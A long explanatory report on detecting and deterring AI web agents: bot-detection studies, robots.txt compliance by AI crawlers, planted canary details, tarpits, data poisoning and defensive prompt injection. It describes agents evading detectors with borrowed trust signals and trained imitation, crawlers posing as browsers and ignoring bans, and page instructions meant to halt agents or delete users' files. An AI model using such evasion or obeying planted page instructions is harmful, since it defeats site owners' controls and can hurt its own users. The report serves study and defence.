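In *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in how people and models solve problems. They gave 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology experiments, to 97 people and three AI models, which each completed the set 50 times. The models did about as well as people on 13 of the tasks. The researchers then compared how the participants had reached their results, for example whether they switched strategy after a loss, or remembered the start and end of a list better than the middle. Song and colleagues' process checks on CAPTCHAs use the same idea.

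Rmus and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 tasks where agents' and people's results matched, a classifier using only the results had an AUC of 0.55, while one using the process had an AUC of 0.88. People and models were also equally accurate on picture-grid CAPTCHAs but clicked through the squares differently.

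An AUC of 0.88 is good evidence of a difference but a poor basis for blocking. If the scores of people and agents follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of people would catch only about 25% of agents. A site could do better by combining several tasks, though each takes up to a minute and visitors already dislike a single CAPTCHA.

Models can also learn to imitate the process. On three text-based tasks, ordinary models passed as human in at most 20% of runs. After researchers trained models on the features the classifier measured, those models passed in 66% of runs on average. On a task they had not trained on, the figure fell to 20%. A defender who kept changing the task would therefore keep some advantage, at least against this kind of training.

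Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, and two of them founded Roundtable, which sells a detector with the same name. They stand to gain if sites start judging visitors by how they complete a task. Their finding that training can defeat a fixed test is somewhat more credible because it goes against that interest.

### Signs of trust that carry over

Ousat and colleagues tested background scoring against attackers who pay for help. They put seven login pages online, each with a different product or setting, and kept them public for more than eight months so the products could gather ordinary traffic. They bought solutions from seven commercial solving services, collected 100 completed attempts from each service on each page it supported, and had each product's maker verify every answer.

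The services beat nearly every puzzle. All seven passed every attempt at the two versions of reCAPTCHA that can show a picture grid. Only two accepted hCaptcha puzzles. Both always passed the easy setting, but one passed the hard setting just 58% of the time. Against the score-only version of reCAPTCHA, the services passed an average of 23% of attempts. Three never passed, and the best passed 63% of the time.

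The likely reason is that a puzzle answer works no matter who supplies it, while a score depends on the session it came from. A solving service uses its own session, which has little of the history that Google's product checks for. However, this result does not extend to all background checks. Cloudflare's Turnstile also relies mostly on them, but all six services that supported it passed every time.

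To find out what the scores depended on, Ousat and colleagues then kept four agents unchanged and varied the signs of trust that accompanied each visit. Without those signs, every visit to the score-only page received 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's default pass mark is 0.5. With them, successful visits scored between 0.7 and 1.0, and each agent got in on at least 18 of 20 attempts. In the few failures, the agent did not finish logging in. In a larger run with two of the agents and several language models, every completed login scored at least 0.9, whichever model the agent used.

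The researchers could carry the signs of trust over from one agent to another and reuse them without further expense. They point out that a higher pass mark would not solve this, because the agents already scored as well as genuine visitors. The problem is hard to design away because a site must trust signs that ordinary people have, or it would turn them away, and an attacker can usually get those signs too. Ousat and colleagues suggest tying trust to a particular device through attestation, in which the device or a trusted party vouches for the visitor cryptographically.

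The study used one desktop browser, with 20 attempts for most conditions. Google can also change its scoring at any time. Turnstile depended more than Google's score on how an agent operated the browser, and it admitted some agents that Google's score rejected.

### Why tests of the same products disagree

In Fayolle and colleagues' study, the score-only reCAPTCHA admitted all three browser-automation programs and five of the six agents when the agents ran in their ordinary modes. In Ousat and colleagues' study, it rejected all four agents when they used their default browsers. Both studies tested two of the same agents. One passed in the first study but failed in the second, and the other failed in both.

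Differences in the test sites could explain much of this. Fayolle and colleagues ran many of their visits from a university network with a good reputation, which they believe is why one of Cloudflare's free tools let even basic scrapers through. Their sites had probably also gathered less traffic than Ousat and colleagues' long-running pages, which matters for a product that learns from past visits. The agents' software also changed during the year, and each site sets its own pass mark.

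Detection rates also depend on the mix of bots tested. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five products on 150 automated sessions each, split equally between simple scripts, browser-automation tools and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. A product that caught every simple script and nothing else would have scored 33%. In *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, Rijo (2026) reported on 1 November on a test by the company Resemble AI that used only disguised AI agents. The six detection tools tested caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of them.

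Roundtable and Resemble AI each tested their own product against rivals, and each came first. Roundtable's detector caught over 86% of the bots, and Resemble AI's caught at least 98.8%. A company that runs such a test can choose agents that its own product handles well, and may know less about how to set up its rivals' products. Neither company measured how often its product blocks people, so a product that blocked everybody would score 100% on both tests. Roundtable acknowledged this gap and said it had not tested determined attackers. Rijo notes that Resemble AI gave no sample size.

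Researchers also differ on whether to count an agent's refusal as a detection. Roundtable counted an agent as caught if hCaptcha showed it a puzzle and it did not solve it, even if it had declined to try. Roundtable therefore describes hCaptcha's result as an upper bound. Ousat and colleagues treated one assistant's refusal to log in as a safety policy rather than a success for the defence.

The near-perfect academic classifiers had an easier task than any of these products. Their training data included examples of every agent, and they only had to choose from a short list. A real site gets visits from new agents and new versions of old ones, and it has to avoid interfering with its customers.

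Detection also depends on which tools a site's owner has bought and switched on. Cloudflare's free tools fully stopped only one of Wang and colleagues' seven agents, and probably recognised that one because it had identified itself. The software-comparison site AIMultiple measured a block rate of 16.0% across 92 domains that use DataDome, which reflects the customers' settings as well as the product's ability. DataDome also surveyed sites beyond its own customers, sending ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular websites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let in all ten, so an agent often needs no disguise.

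### A limit on every test

Better engineering cannot remove every error, because people and agents sometimes produce exactly the same evidence. Suppose that a site measures something about each visit and blocks the visit if the measurement falls into a certain set. Let D be the detection rate, or the share of agents that the site blocks, and let F be the false-positive rate, or the share of people that it blocks. Then for any test:

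D ≤ F + TV

TV is the total variation distance between people's and agents' behaviour. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of measurements, between the probability that an agent's measurements fall in the set and the probability that a person's do. TV is 0 if people and agents behave identically and 1 if their behaviour never overlaps. D is the probability that an agent's measurements fall in the set that the site blocks, and F is the same probability for a person. D − F is therefore one of these differences, so it cannot exceed TV.

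As an invented example, imagine a site that measures only how long visitors take to fill in a form:

| Time taken | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 40% |
| Medium | 50% | 45% |
| Long | 40% | 15% |

With categories like these, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns: ½ × (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.30. If the site blocks every visitor who takes a short time, it catches 40% of agents and 10% of people, which is the highest detection rate the formula allows at 10% false positives. If it can tolerate only 1% false positives, the formula allows at most 31% detection, but the best the site can do is block one in ten of the quick visitors at random, which stops 4% of agents and 1% of people.

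The site can do far better if it knows that many visits came from the same visitor. Suppose it waits for 20 visits and blocks anyone who was quick on at least six of them. A typical person is quick twice in 20 visits, and a typical agent eight times. The rule catches 87% of agents and wrongly blocks 1.1% of people. With 50 visits and a cut-off of 12, it catches 99.4% of agents and blocks 0.3% of people. Chance largely averages out over many visits, while the difference in habits remains. The total variation distance between people's and agents' series of visits therefore approaches 1 as the series grow.

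This calculation assumes that a visitor's speed on one visit is unrelated to their speed on the next. But someone who types fast, or whose browser fills in forms automatically, will be quick on nearly every visit, so the rule will almost certainly block them. The site also needs a login or another identifier to link the visits, so it keeps records on the people it wanted to protect from inconvenience.

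Extra layers of evidence help in a similar way. A new measurement can increase the total variation distance (TV) but cannot reduce it. In Fayolle and colleagues' results, address and connection were each weak alone but much stronger together. Imitation reduces the distance. If agents match people on everything a site measures, TV is 0 and the site does no better than blocking visitors at random. Google's score did about that poorly on Ousat and colleagues' trusted agents, although other evidence might still have distinguished them from people.

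### When most of the blocked visitors are people

A detector's usefulness also depends on how many of the visits it judges are automated. Take a million visits and a detector that catches 95% of automated ones and wrongly blocks 1% of people:

| Automated share of visits | Automated visits blocked | Human visits blocked | Human share of blocked visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
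| 0.5% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 68% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows, but the second has so many people that 1% of them outnumber all the agents. To keep people below 5% of blocked visits in that case, the site would need a false-positive rate of about 0.025%, or one person in 4,000.

The second row should be compared with the share of software among the visitors left after a site filters out bots that declare themselves or are simple scripts, which it can do before it calculates a score. Many bots are of these kinds, so the row may be realistic even though bots make more than half of all requests for web pages. Nobody knows the remaining share, because detectors count well-disguised software as human. It also varies between sites. More than 95% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 involved shopping, media or travel, according to the HUMAN Security data in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*,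 so a public library's website probably sees fewer agents than the average site.

A site can reduce the harm from mistaking people for software by blocking only the clearest cases and giving visitors it is unsure about a second check, such as a puzzle. A person it wrongly suspects then loses half a minute instead of being unable to make a purchase. But the site will probably misjudge the same people repeatedly, because someone with an unusual browser or network looks just as unusual on the next visit.

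Few public figures show how often detectors wrongly flag people, and the academic samples are too small to settle it. If a detector wrongly flags none of 56 people, its true false-positive rate could still be around 5%, which would be ruinous for most shops. DataDome publishes a rate below 0.01%, which AIMultiple explains as fewer than one human seeing a challenge "per 10,000 served". It is unclear whether the 10,000 are people or challenges. If they are challenges, the figure belongs in the last column of the table and is not a false-positive rate. If about 5% of visits are challenged, it would mean that the detector challenges about one human visit in 200,000, a rate 20 times lower than one in 10,000.

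## Why do some crawlers stay out when asked, and others not?

A site doesn't need to detect a crawler that gives its real name and follows the site's instructions. Site owners put these instructions in robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of the site. Each set of rules begins with a crawler's name, or an asterisk for all crawlers, and lists the pages it may or may not open. For example, the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay out of the whole site.

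The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, when site owners wanted a way to distinguish cooperative crawlers from disruptive ones, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026). The server delivers a page whether or not the crawler has read robots.txt, so the rules work only if the operator has programmed the crawler to obey them.

Search engines had good reasons to obey. They needed access to the same sites year after year, and anyone could see from their results which pages they had copied. They also lost little by obeying, because most site owners wanted to appear in search results. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites and found that only 4.0% excluded Google's search crawler from the whole site, a share that had been stable since 2023.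 AI crawlers send sites few readers, and Bandara and colleagues report that nearly seven times as many sites blocked them as blocked search crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026.

### Which sites exclude AI crawlers?

Almost no sites had rules about AI crawlers in early 2023. That August, OpenAI announced that site owners could use robots.txt to exclude GPTBot, and many did. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) followed 40,455 popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. After the first surge, 12–14% of the largest sites and 8–10% of the others excluded at least one AI crawler completely. Zyte, which sells web data, surveyed 11,100 landing pages for its *State of Web Access 2026* and found that 12.7% named AI crawlers in an exclusion rule. The samples differ, but they suggest that exclusions have grown modestly across the web as a whole since 2024.

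Differences between kinds of site are much larger. The first four rows below come from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data for August and September 2025, and the last two from Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' data for sites with a valid robots.txt file:

| Sites | Number | Crawler excluded | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited million | 1,000,000 | GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Most visited thousand | 1,000 | GPTBot | 25.2% |
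| Shopping sites in the top million | about 186,000 | GPTBot | 4.0% |
| News outlets | 3,668 | GPTBot | 34.2% |
| Reputable news sites | 3,179 | at least one AI crawler | 60.0% |
| Misinformation sites | 493 | at least one AI crawler | 9.1% |

Among reputable news sites, the share had been only 23% in September 2023. News publishers have the most to lose when AI answers replace visits to their sites, whereas shops may gain customers from those answers. Publishers of misinformation may want models to repeat what they write.

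A site owner who has not excluded crawlers has not necessarily consented to crawling. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* also surveyed 203 artists, of whom 59% had never heard of robots.txt, although over 97% wanted some way to keep AI crawlers out. In a separate sample of more than 1,100 artists' personal websites, most used hosting companies that did not let the artists edit robots.txt.

Publishers can also use exclusions to bargain for licensing deals. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had signed licensing agreements with OpenAI.

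### Which crawlers obey?

Large training crawlers that identify themselves mostly stay out when asked. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested crawlers on the researchers' own sites and found that, among the major ones collecting training data, only ByteDance's disregarded robots.txt. Most crawlers working for AI assistants also disregarded it.

That second group includes live fetchers, which open a page when a user's question calls for it. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested several of them between September and November 2026 by asking AI services about pages on two sites the researchers ran. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's or xAI's fetchers. Both sites allowed all visitors, so the experiment couldn't show which fetchers would break a ban, but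 a fetcher that never reads the rules is unlikely to follow them. xAI's fetcher, which used more than a thousand networks, also presented itself as an ordinary browser, so site owners have no name to list in robots.txt.

These differences match what the companies say. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt "may not apply" to its live fetcher because a user starts each visit. Perplexity and Google take similar positions, while Anthropic says that all three of its crawlers comply, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). The robots.txt standard defines rules for crawlers and does not mention visits that a user triggers. OpenAI's argument has some force, since nobody expects a person's browser to check robots.txt, but it is weaker if the company keeps the page for other people. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI,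 Anthropic and xAI all answered one user's question from a copy fetched for another.

Traffic data show that exclusions often fail against live fetchers. About 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached pages the sites had excluded, PPC Land reports. OpenAI's fetcher did so on nearly half of the sites that had excluded it by name. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, regardless of what the operator has promised. These numbers are a poor way to rank companies, because a fetcher that few sites exclude has few chances to break a rule, and a scraper can identify itself as a well-known crawler.

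Search engines' crawlers do not always comply either. Chen and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which bots complied less as the rules became stricter and search crawlers were among the least compliant.

A web agent may have no fixed policy on whether to stay out. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) gave six AI models a tool for fetching pages and told them to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid it. With a plain instruction, five of the six almost never held back, and the sixth, Grok, did so 11% of the time. When the researchers added the site's rules to the instruction, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each held back more than 70% of the time. These three could evidently apply the rules but rarely did so unprompted. The 180 people in a comparison group complied about as rarely as the agents.

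ScrapeBench only partly tests whether agents obey robots.txt. Of its 1,626 sites, 1,024 forbade scraping only in their terms of service. ScrapeBench also counted a robots.txt file as a ban if it merely named an AI company's crawler, and an agent fetching one page for one user could reasonably conclude that such a rule did not apply to it.

Commercial scrapers comply least. When TollBit ran several against its own server, none requested robots.txt before opening the page, and all presented themselves as ordinary browsers.

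### What does a company gain by ignoring the request?

Suppose that two AI companies compete and that each must decide whether to honour robots.txt. The table gives one company's payoff in invented units, and its rival faces the same choice:

| The company's choice | Rival honours | Rival ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Honour requests | 3 | 1 |
| Ignore them, without consequences | 4 | 2 |
| Ignore them, at an expected cost of 2 | 2 | 0 |

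If there are no consequences, a company gains one unit more by ignoring requests to stay out, whatever its rival does. But if both companies ignore them, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both complied, because sites put up defences that make collection more expensive for everyone. If ignoring the requests carries an expected loss of 2, complying becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

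The expected cost depends on whether anyone can trace the visit. Let *g* be the gain from ignoring a request, *p* the probability that the site connects the visit with the company, and *c* the loss that follows. Honouring the request is better if:

*p* × *c* > *g*

In the table, *g* is 1, so if *c* is 2, the company should comply whenever *p* is above one half. For a crawler that uses its operator's name, *p* is close to 1. The loss, *c*, may include lawsuits, failed licensing talks and blocks on many sites at once. Cloudflare, which serves more than 20% of web domains, says it will withdraw trusted status from bots that abuse its signals about permitted use. A disguised scraper has a much lower *p*, and its operator may have no reputation or licensing talks to protect.

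Crawlers that ignore requests to stay out can collect more material, though its value is hard to measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text for training models, drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. More than 20% of the text gathered before 2024 came from pages whose sites had barred Common Crawl by August 2025. A company that obeys loses access to material its older rivals may already hold. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the educational quality of what Common Crawl could still collect, so the loss has probably been bearable.

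This model fits the contrast between declared training crawlers and disguised scrapers. It explains live fetchers less well, since OpenAI's identifies itself but does not check the rules. Ignoring the rules may gain a company more in this case, because a missing page spoils an answer that a user is waiting for, and the expected loss may be smaller, because the company can say that the user asked for the page. But Anthropic faces much the same incentives and sets its fetcher to comply, so company policy matters too.

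A company that intends to ignore robots.txt has good reason not to declare its crawler, which could also explain the contrast. Declared crawlers could therefore comply more often even if using a known name restrained no one.

### Which collectors supply which chatbots?

A site's logs show who took a page but not who used it. To find out, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies for *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. Each site contained ten details, such as a home town or a favourite food. The server gave every visitor different details, counting each combination of declared name and network as a separate visitor. If only one visitor had read that Alice, one of the invented people, came from New York, a chatbot that repeated this had probably received the text through that visitor.

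The researchers left the sites online for two months and then questioned 22 chatbots in March and April 2026. They accepted a link only if at least two details matched, since a chatbot might guess one by chance. They traced text to 18 of the chatbots and found three routes:

- Many chatbots used crawlers that their companies had publicly declared.
- Ten returned text that the site had served to the search crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or Brave. In many cases the chatbot's developer had no connection with the search company.
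- Six returned text that the site had served to visitors presenting themselves as ordinary browsers. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used many such identities.

Anthropic's own crawlers obey robots.txt, but Claude's answers contained details served only to Brave's search crawler. A site owner who excludes Anthropic's crawlers by name may therefore still find their text in Claude's answers, and would also have to leave Brave's search index to prevent it.

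Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and banned all crawlers from the other ten through robots.txt. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning text from both groups. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai was the only one that returned nothing from either. The researchers point out that search engines and AI companies had already stored the pages, so the results do not prove that any crawler broke the ban. Sites that had banned crawlers from the first day would have been a fairer test of robots.txt, but the study included none.

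### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of undeclared crawling. Cloudflare said it had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, banned all crawlers in robots.txt, and found that Perplexity could still describe the sites' contents. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity switched to an undeclared crawler that posed as an ordinary browser and changed networks. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

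Perplexity rejected the accusation. It said Cloudflare had mistaken an outside browser service's traffic for Perplexity's, and that Perplexity used this service only occasionally. It also argued that its assistant is not crawling when it opens a page to answer a user's question.

The point about the outside service affects estimates of how much traffic came from Perplexity, but it does not explain how Perplexity could describe the test sites. The argument about users might explain this, because Cloudflare's staff triggered the visits by asking Perplexity about those sites. But even if a user's question justifies ignoring robots.txt, it does not justify posing as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the dispute.

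Seiden and colleagues' later results are more favorable to Perplexity. They traced its answers to its declared crawler and to Google's search crawler, and found no link to visitors posing as browsers. By the second week of the robots.txt ban, Perplexity had also stopped returning the planted details. The company may have changed its practice since 2025. It may also have had no reason to use a disguise in the study, since the sites were open to its declared crawler at first.

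### Does blocking send demand to hidden scrapers?

Emmons suspects a shift to evasive scrapers, which is plausible because AI companies can obtain a site's text in other ways. According to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations*, an AI system may take titles and short extracts from search results without opening the page. Reddit has alleged in a lawsuit that Perplexity obtained Reddit's content with the help of scraping companies, one of which took it from Google's results.

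However, the existence of other routes does not show that blocking causes companies to use them. In the first stage of Seiden and colleagues' study, chatbots already drew on search indexes and browser-like visitors when the sites had no robots.txt file. Some developers evidently prefer these routes for other reasons, such as cost or convenience. Site owners who notice more scraping may also respond by blocking the crawlers they can name, in which case scraping and blocking would rise together even if the blocks had no effect on scrapers.

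A better test would compare the change at sites that block with the change at similar sites that do not:

effect of blocking = change at blocking sites − change at comparison sites

Suppose hidden scraping rises from 100 to 160 visits a day at sites that block AI crawlers, and from 100 to 140 at sites that don't. Blocking would then account for 20 of the 60 additional visits at the sites that block, since the other sites gained 40 without it.

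*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) applies this method to the number of visits publishers receive. It uses differences in when publishers began blocking, and checks whether they did so because they expected traffic to change. For the 50 largest publishers, it estimates a loss of about 7% of visits, although the margin of error just includes zero. For those ranked 101 to 500, the estimate is slightly positive and even less certain.

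Repeating this for hidden scrapers would be harder because sites cannot count them reliably. Planted details could help, since they reveal a hidden scraper when a chatbot repeats them. Researchers would need to randomly assign some of a set of similar sites to block the named crawlers, then check whether chatbots repeat more of the text served to unnamed visitors at those sites than at the others. They would also need to follow the sites until chatbots no longer answered from stored copies. If both groups showed the same increase, blocking would not be its cause.

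## What happens when defenders mislead the collecting agent?

When a site blocks a disguised scraper, the operator can guess from the failed requests that the site has recognised it, change the disguise and try again. Some defenders therefore let a suspected agent in and mislead it. They lead it through worthless pages, give it false or damaged text, or show it instructions meant to make an AI system stop or deviate from its task.

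### Decoy pages

Cloudflare introduced a decoy system called AI Labyrinth on 19 March 2025. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking had alerted scrapers' operators and led them to change their approach. If a customer switches the system on, Cloudflare adds invisible links to the pages it serves to suspected scrapers. The links lead to pages that an AI model wrote in advance, and a crawler that follows them wastes effort on text unrelated to the site. Cloudflare also reasons that no person would go four links deep into these pages, so it treats any visitor who does as a bot and uses the record to improve its detection.

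Cloudflare put real scientific facts in the decoys to avoid spreading misinformation, and marked them as pages search engines should not index. But its announcement has no figures on how much effort the maze wastes or how many bots it catches. Fayolle and colleagues left the maze out of their comparison of defences because it diverts bots instead of blocking them, so the case that it works rests on Cloudflare's own claims.

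Volunteers have built similar traps, known as tarpits. One of the best known, Nepenthes, appeared in January 2025. It responds slowly and generates endless pages that link to one another. Their text comes from a Markov chain, a simple statistical model that picks each word based on the few words before it, so short phrases look normal but whole passages make no sense.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured how a second tarpit, Iocaine, affects a crawler by sending one through the tarpit and through an ordinary site with pages of similar size. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit it found an average of 4.37 new addresses per request, and when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses to visit.

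A tarpit can thus hold a crawler until the crawler reaches a limit set by its operator, but that limit also caps the damage. A crawler that opens at most 1,500 pages per site wastes at most 1,500 requests, and the tarpit's owner has to answer all of them. The researchers used their own crawler and did not estimate costs in money, so their results are weak evidence of what AI companies lose. The closest evidence from the field comes from Emmons's media company, where most training crawlers cut back. Those crawlers had declared who they were, however, and a disguised scraper might react differently.

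Decoys can also protect web applications from AI programs that scan for security weaknesses. *WebMaze* (2026) describes a system that generated 8 to 405 decoy pages for each of 12 applications. Each application had at most 200 real pages, so the decoys can outnumber the real ones.

### False or damaged text

Cloaking, the practice of serving visitors different content depending on who they appear to be, has a bad reputation. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes its use in phishing, where criminals show security scanners a harmless version of a site and victims a malicious one. A defender who uses cloaking against scrapers gives people the real page and suspected agents a false one.

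Zhang and colleagues studied a service that supplies false pages to other sites. A site owner forwards requests from suspected crawlers to the service, which responds with newly generated text or code containing deliberate mistakes. Its developer hopes the mistakes will end up in training data, which is called data poisoning. Three researchers checked 322 samples by hand and found invented facts, faulty logic or other errors in 68% of them.

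Developers filter web pages and code for quality before they train a model, so Zhang and colleagues ran the false material through four publicly documented sets of filters:

| Material | Filters | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Text from two tarpits | three sets for web text | 0–6.7% |
| Text from the poisoning service | same | 0.1–50.8% |
| Unfiltered web pages | same | 0.2–15.3% |
| Code from the poisoning service | one set for code | 93.6% |
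| Unfiltered code from public repositories | same | 95.0% |

The filters kept few ordinary web pages partly because most of the sample was not in English. They removed most of the tarpits' nonsense but little of the faulty code, because they check whether code has the right form, not whether it works correctly. Form also mattered for text. When the researchers rebuilt another tarpit and changed one detail of its formatting, the share of its text that one set of filters kept fell from 91.9% to 16.4%.

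Some false material has already reached collections that developers use. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from two tarpits and the poisoning service in the first half of 2026. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a training collection drawn from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents.

One page in 443 million is very unlikely to affect a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one to test this. They cite earlier research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. But the attackers in that research designed every document for the same purpose, and it would probably take far more scattered mistakes on unrelated subjects to do noticeable harm. The result for code is also partly hypothetical, because the filters were built for files from public repositories and somebody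 would first have to upload the faulty code there.

A defender can also damage text without making it false. Many AI agents compress a long page before working with it, and *Out of Sight* (2026) proposes text that loses information in this step but looks almost the same to readers, with a visible difference of 1.4%. It reports up to 75.8% more degradation than the strongest earlier method. That figure compares two methods and does not measure how much an agent would still understand. The visual comparison also leaves out people who hear the text through screen readers.

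### Instructions for the visiting agent

An AI system receives its user's request and a web page's content as a single stream of text, so it may follow instructions written on the page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection and usually study it as an attack. *Web Intellectual Property at Risk* (2025) proposes it as a defence for publishers when crawlers ignore their robots.txt rules.

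Some site owners already put instructions aimed at AI agents in their pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl and found such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Site operators wrote about 80% of the instructions, and outside contributors, such as people posting job advertisements or comments, wrote the rest. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained instructions then.

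With two more sources, the researchers collected 15,387 examples and sorted them by aim, sometimes giving one example several labels. Of these, 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, 3,096 to expose AI visitors, and 8,894 to disrupt the agent, mostly by making it produce rubbish. Khodayari and colleagues class the disruptive group as offensive, but a site owner who wants to spoil a scraper's results might write the same thing.

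Most of these instructions probably achieve little. The researchers took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models obeyed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text were the most susceptible, at 8%, while proprietary models obeyed in 0.6% of runs. Summarising is a simple task, however, and an agent that can click and buy things may respond differently.

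*PIIGuard* (Liu, Zha and Chen, 2026) used an automated search to find wording that keeps AI assistants from passing on the contact details on a page. When the researchers gave the page's code directly to three models, the text protected at least 97% of the details, and the models could still answer other questions about the page. When two of the models opened live pages through their browsing tools, protection ranged from 6% to 100%, depending on the model and the text's position. At the low end, the text worked no better than having no defence.

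### Does deception keep scrapers from adapting?

Deception is meant to hide detection from the collector and make collection more expensive. It plausibly hides detection. Many chatbots repeated the details that Seiden and colleagues had varied from visitor to visitor, so the companies behind the chatbots either missed the inconsistencies or did not act on them. But the people on those sites were invented, and nobody else had written about them. A collector could more easily notice a false version of a newspaper article by comparing it with copies elsewhere.

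Cloudflare's argument also depends on scraper operators adapting more slowly when deceived than when blocked. None of these evaluations tested that. A good experiment would randomly assign suspected scrapers to a block or a maze and record how long each took to return in a new disguise.

The crawl experiment supports the cost argument, but operators can respond with tighter limits, and defenders have costs too. A week after Cloudflare's announcement, Bruce Schneier predicted in *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) that scrapers would become stealthier and better at filtering out decoys, that defenders would respond in kind, and that the contest would waste a lot of energy.

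### Who else gets misled?

Any detector sometimes mistakes a person for software. A person who is blocked knows something has gone wrong and can complain, but one who is shown a false price or a doctored article may believe it. AI Labyrinth reduces this risk by putting its decoys behind links that people cannot see. The risk is greater if a defender replaces the page itself. None of the evaluations counted the people who received false pages, so the concern is reasonable but unmeasured.

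There is much stronger evidence that deception harms agents a site would want to admit. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested four texts meant to halt agents carrying out harmful tasks, such as harassment or collecting personal data. They then put the same texts on websites where an agent running GPT-5.2 attempted 250 harmless tasks. Without the texts, the agent completed 78.7% of these tasks. The text that halted the most malicious runs (53%) cut this to 0.8%. Another left it at 48.4% but halted only 6% of malicious runs. The best compromise halted 50% of malicious runs and let the agent complete 22% of the harmless tasks.

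Lee and colleagues ran each test once and used only one model for the harmless tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. They conclude that the texts stop whatever agent reads them. The PIIGuard results suggest that a narrower instruction does less damage, since the models still answered other questions. Even so, a reader who uses an assistant to find a reporter's published email address and send a tip would face the same obstacle as a spammer.

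Hostile instructions could also harm an assistant's user. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a site that tries to lure AI visitors to a page whose text never stops loading, and others with commands meant to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google considers the destructive commands unlikely to succeed and thinks most come from people experimenting or playing pranks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of instructions it classed as malicious rose by 32%. Khodayari and colleagues found 157 examples containing commands meant to cause damage, but neither study reports a user who lost any files.

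False material has reached crawlers that defenders did not mean to deceive. According to Google, Common Crawl skips sites that ban crawlers, yet it collected hundreds of pages from tarpits and the poisoning service. The Nepenthes site did not ban crawlers from its maze, so it also caught one that would have obeyed a ban. A defender could avoid this by banning crawlers from the maze in robots.txt, so that only those that ignored the ban would enter. The three sites belonged to the tools' developers, and the researchers found no record in Common Crawl of the one independent installation of the poisoning service they checked. It is therefore unclear how often ordinary sites cause the same problem.

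Chatbots can pass false text on to the public, as they did with the details Seiden and colleagues planted. Those details were harmless, but if a shop gave false prices to a suspected scraper, a chatbot could repeat them to the shop's own customers.

Collectors can also remove some of the deceptive material. Liu and colleagues had a second model clean each page before the assistant read it. They had designed the protective text to survive cleaning, but it then protected between 10.5% and 86% of the contact details, depending on the cleaner's instructions and the text's position. Plausible mistakes are harder to remove. Six language models checked the poisoning service's output for defects, and their agreement with the human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

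Nonsense does little harm to other readers, but collectors can filter most of it out. Believable errors are more likely to get past the filters, but they are also more likely to mislead anyone who later comes across them. Cloudflare avoids this trade-off by filling its maze with true statements, so the maze can waste a scraper's resources but cannot corrupt what a model learns.

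## Do these contests settle down?

Some contests between collectors and defenders end. Most of the training crawlers in Emmons's logs cut back once the media company slowed its responses, and neither side then had much reason to change again. Other contests have gone on for decades. When each side can respond to the other, there are four possible outcomes in the long run:

| Outcome | Tactics | Spending | Collector's success rate |
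|---|---|---|---|
| One side gives up | stop changing | falls | near 0% or 100% |
| Both stop at a tolerable level | change little | steady | steady, somewhere in between |
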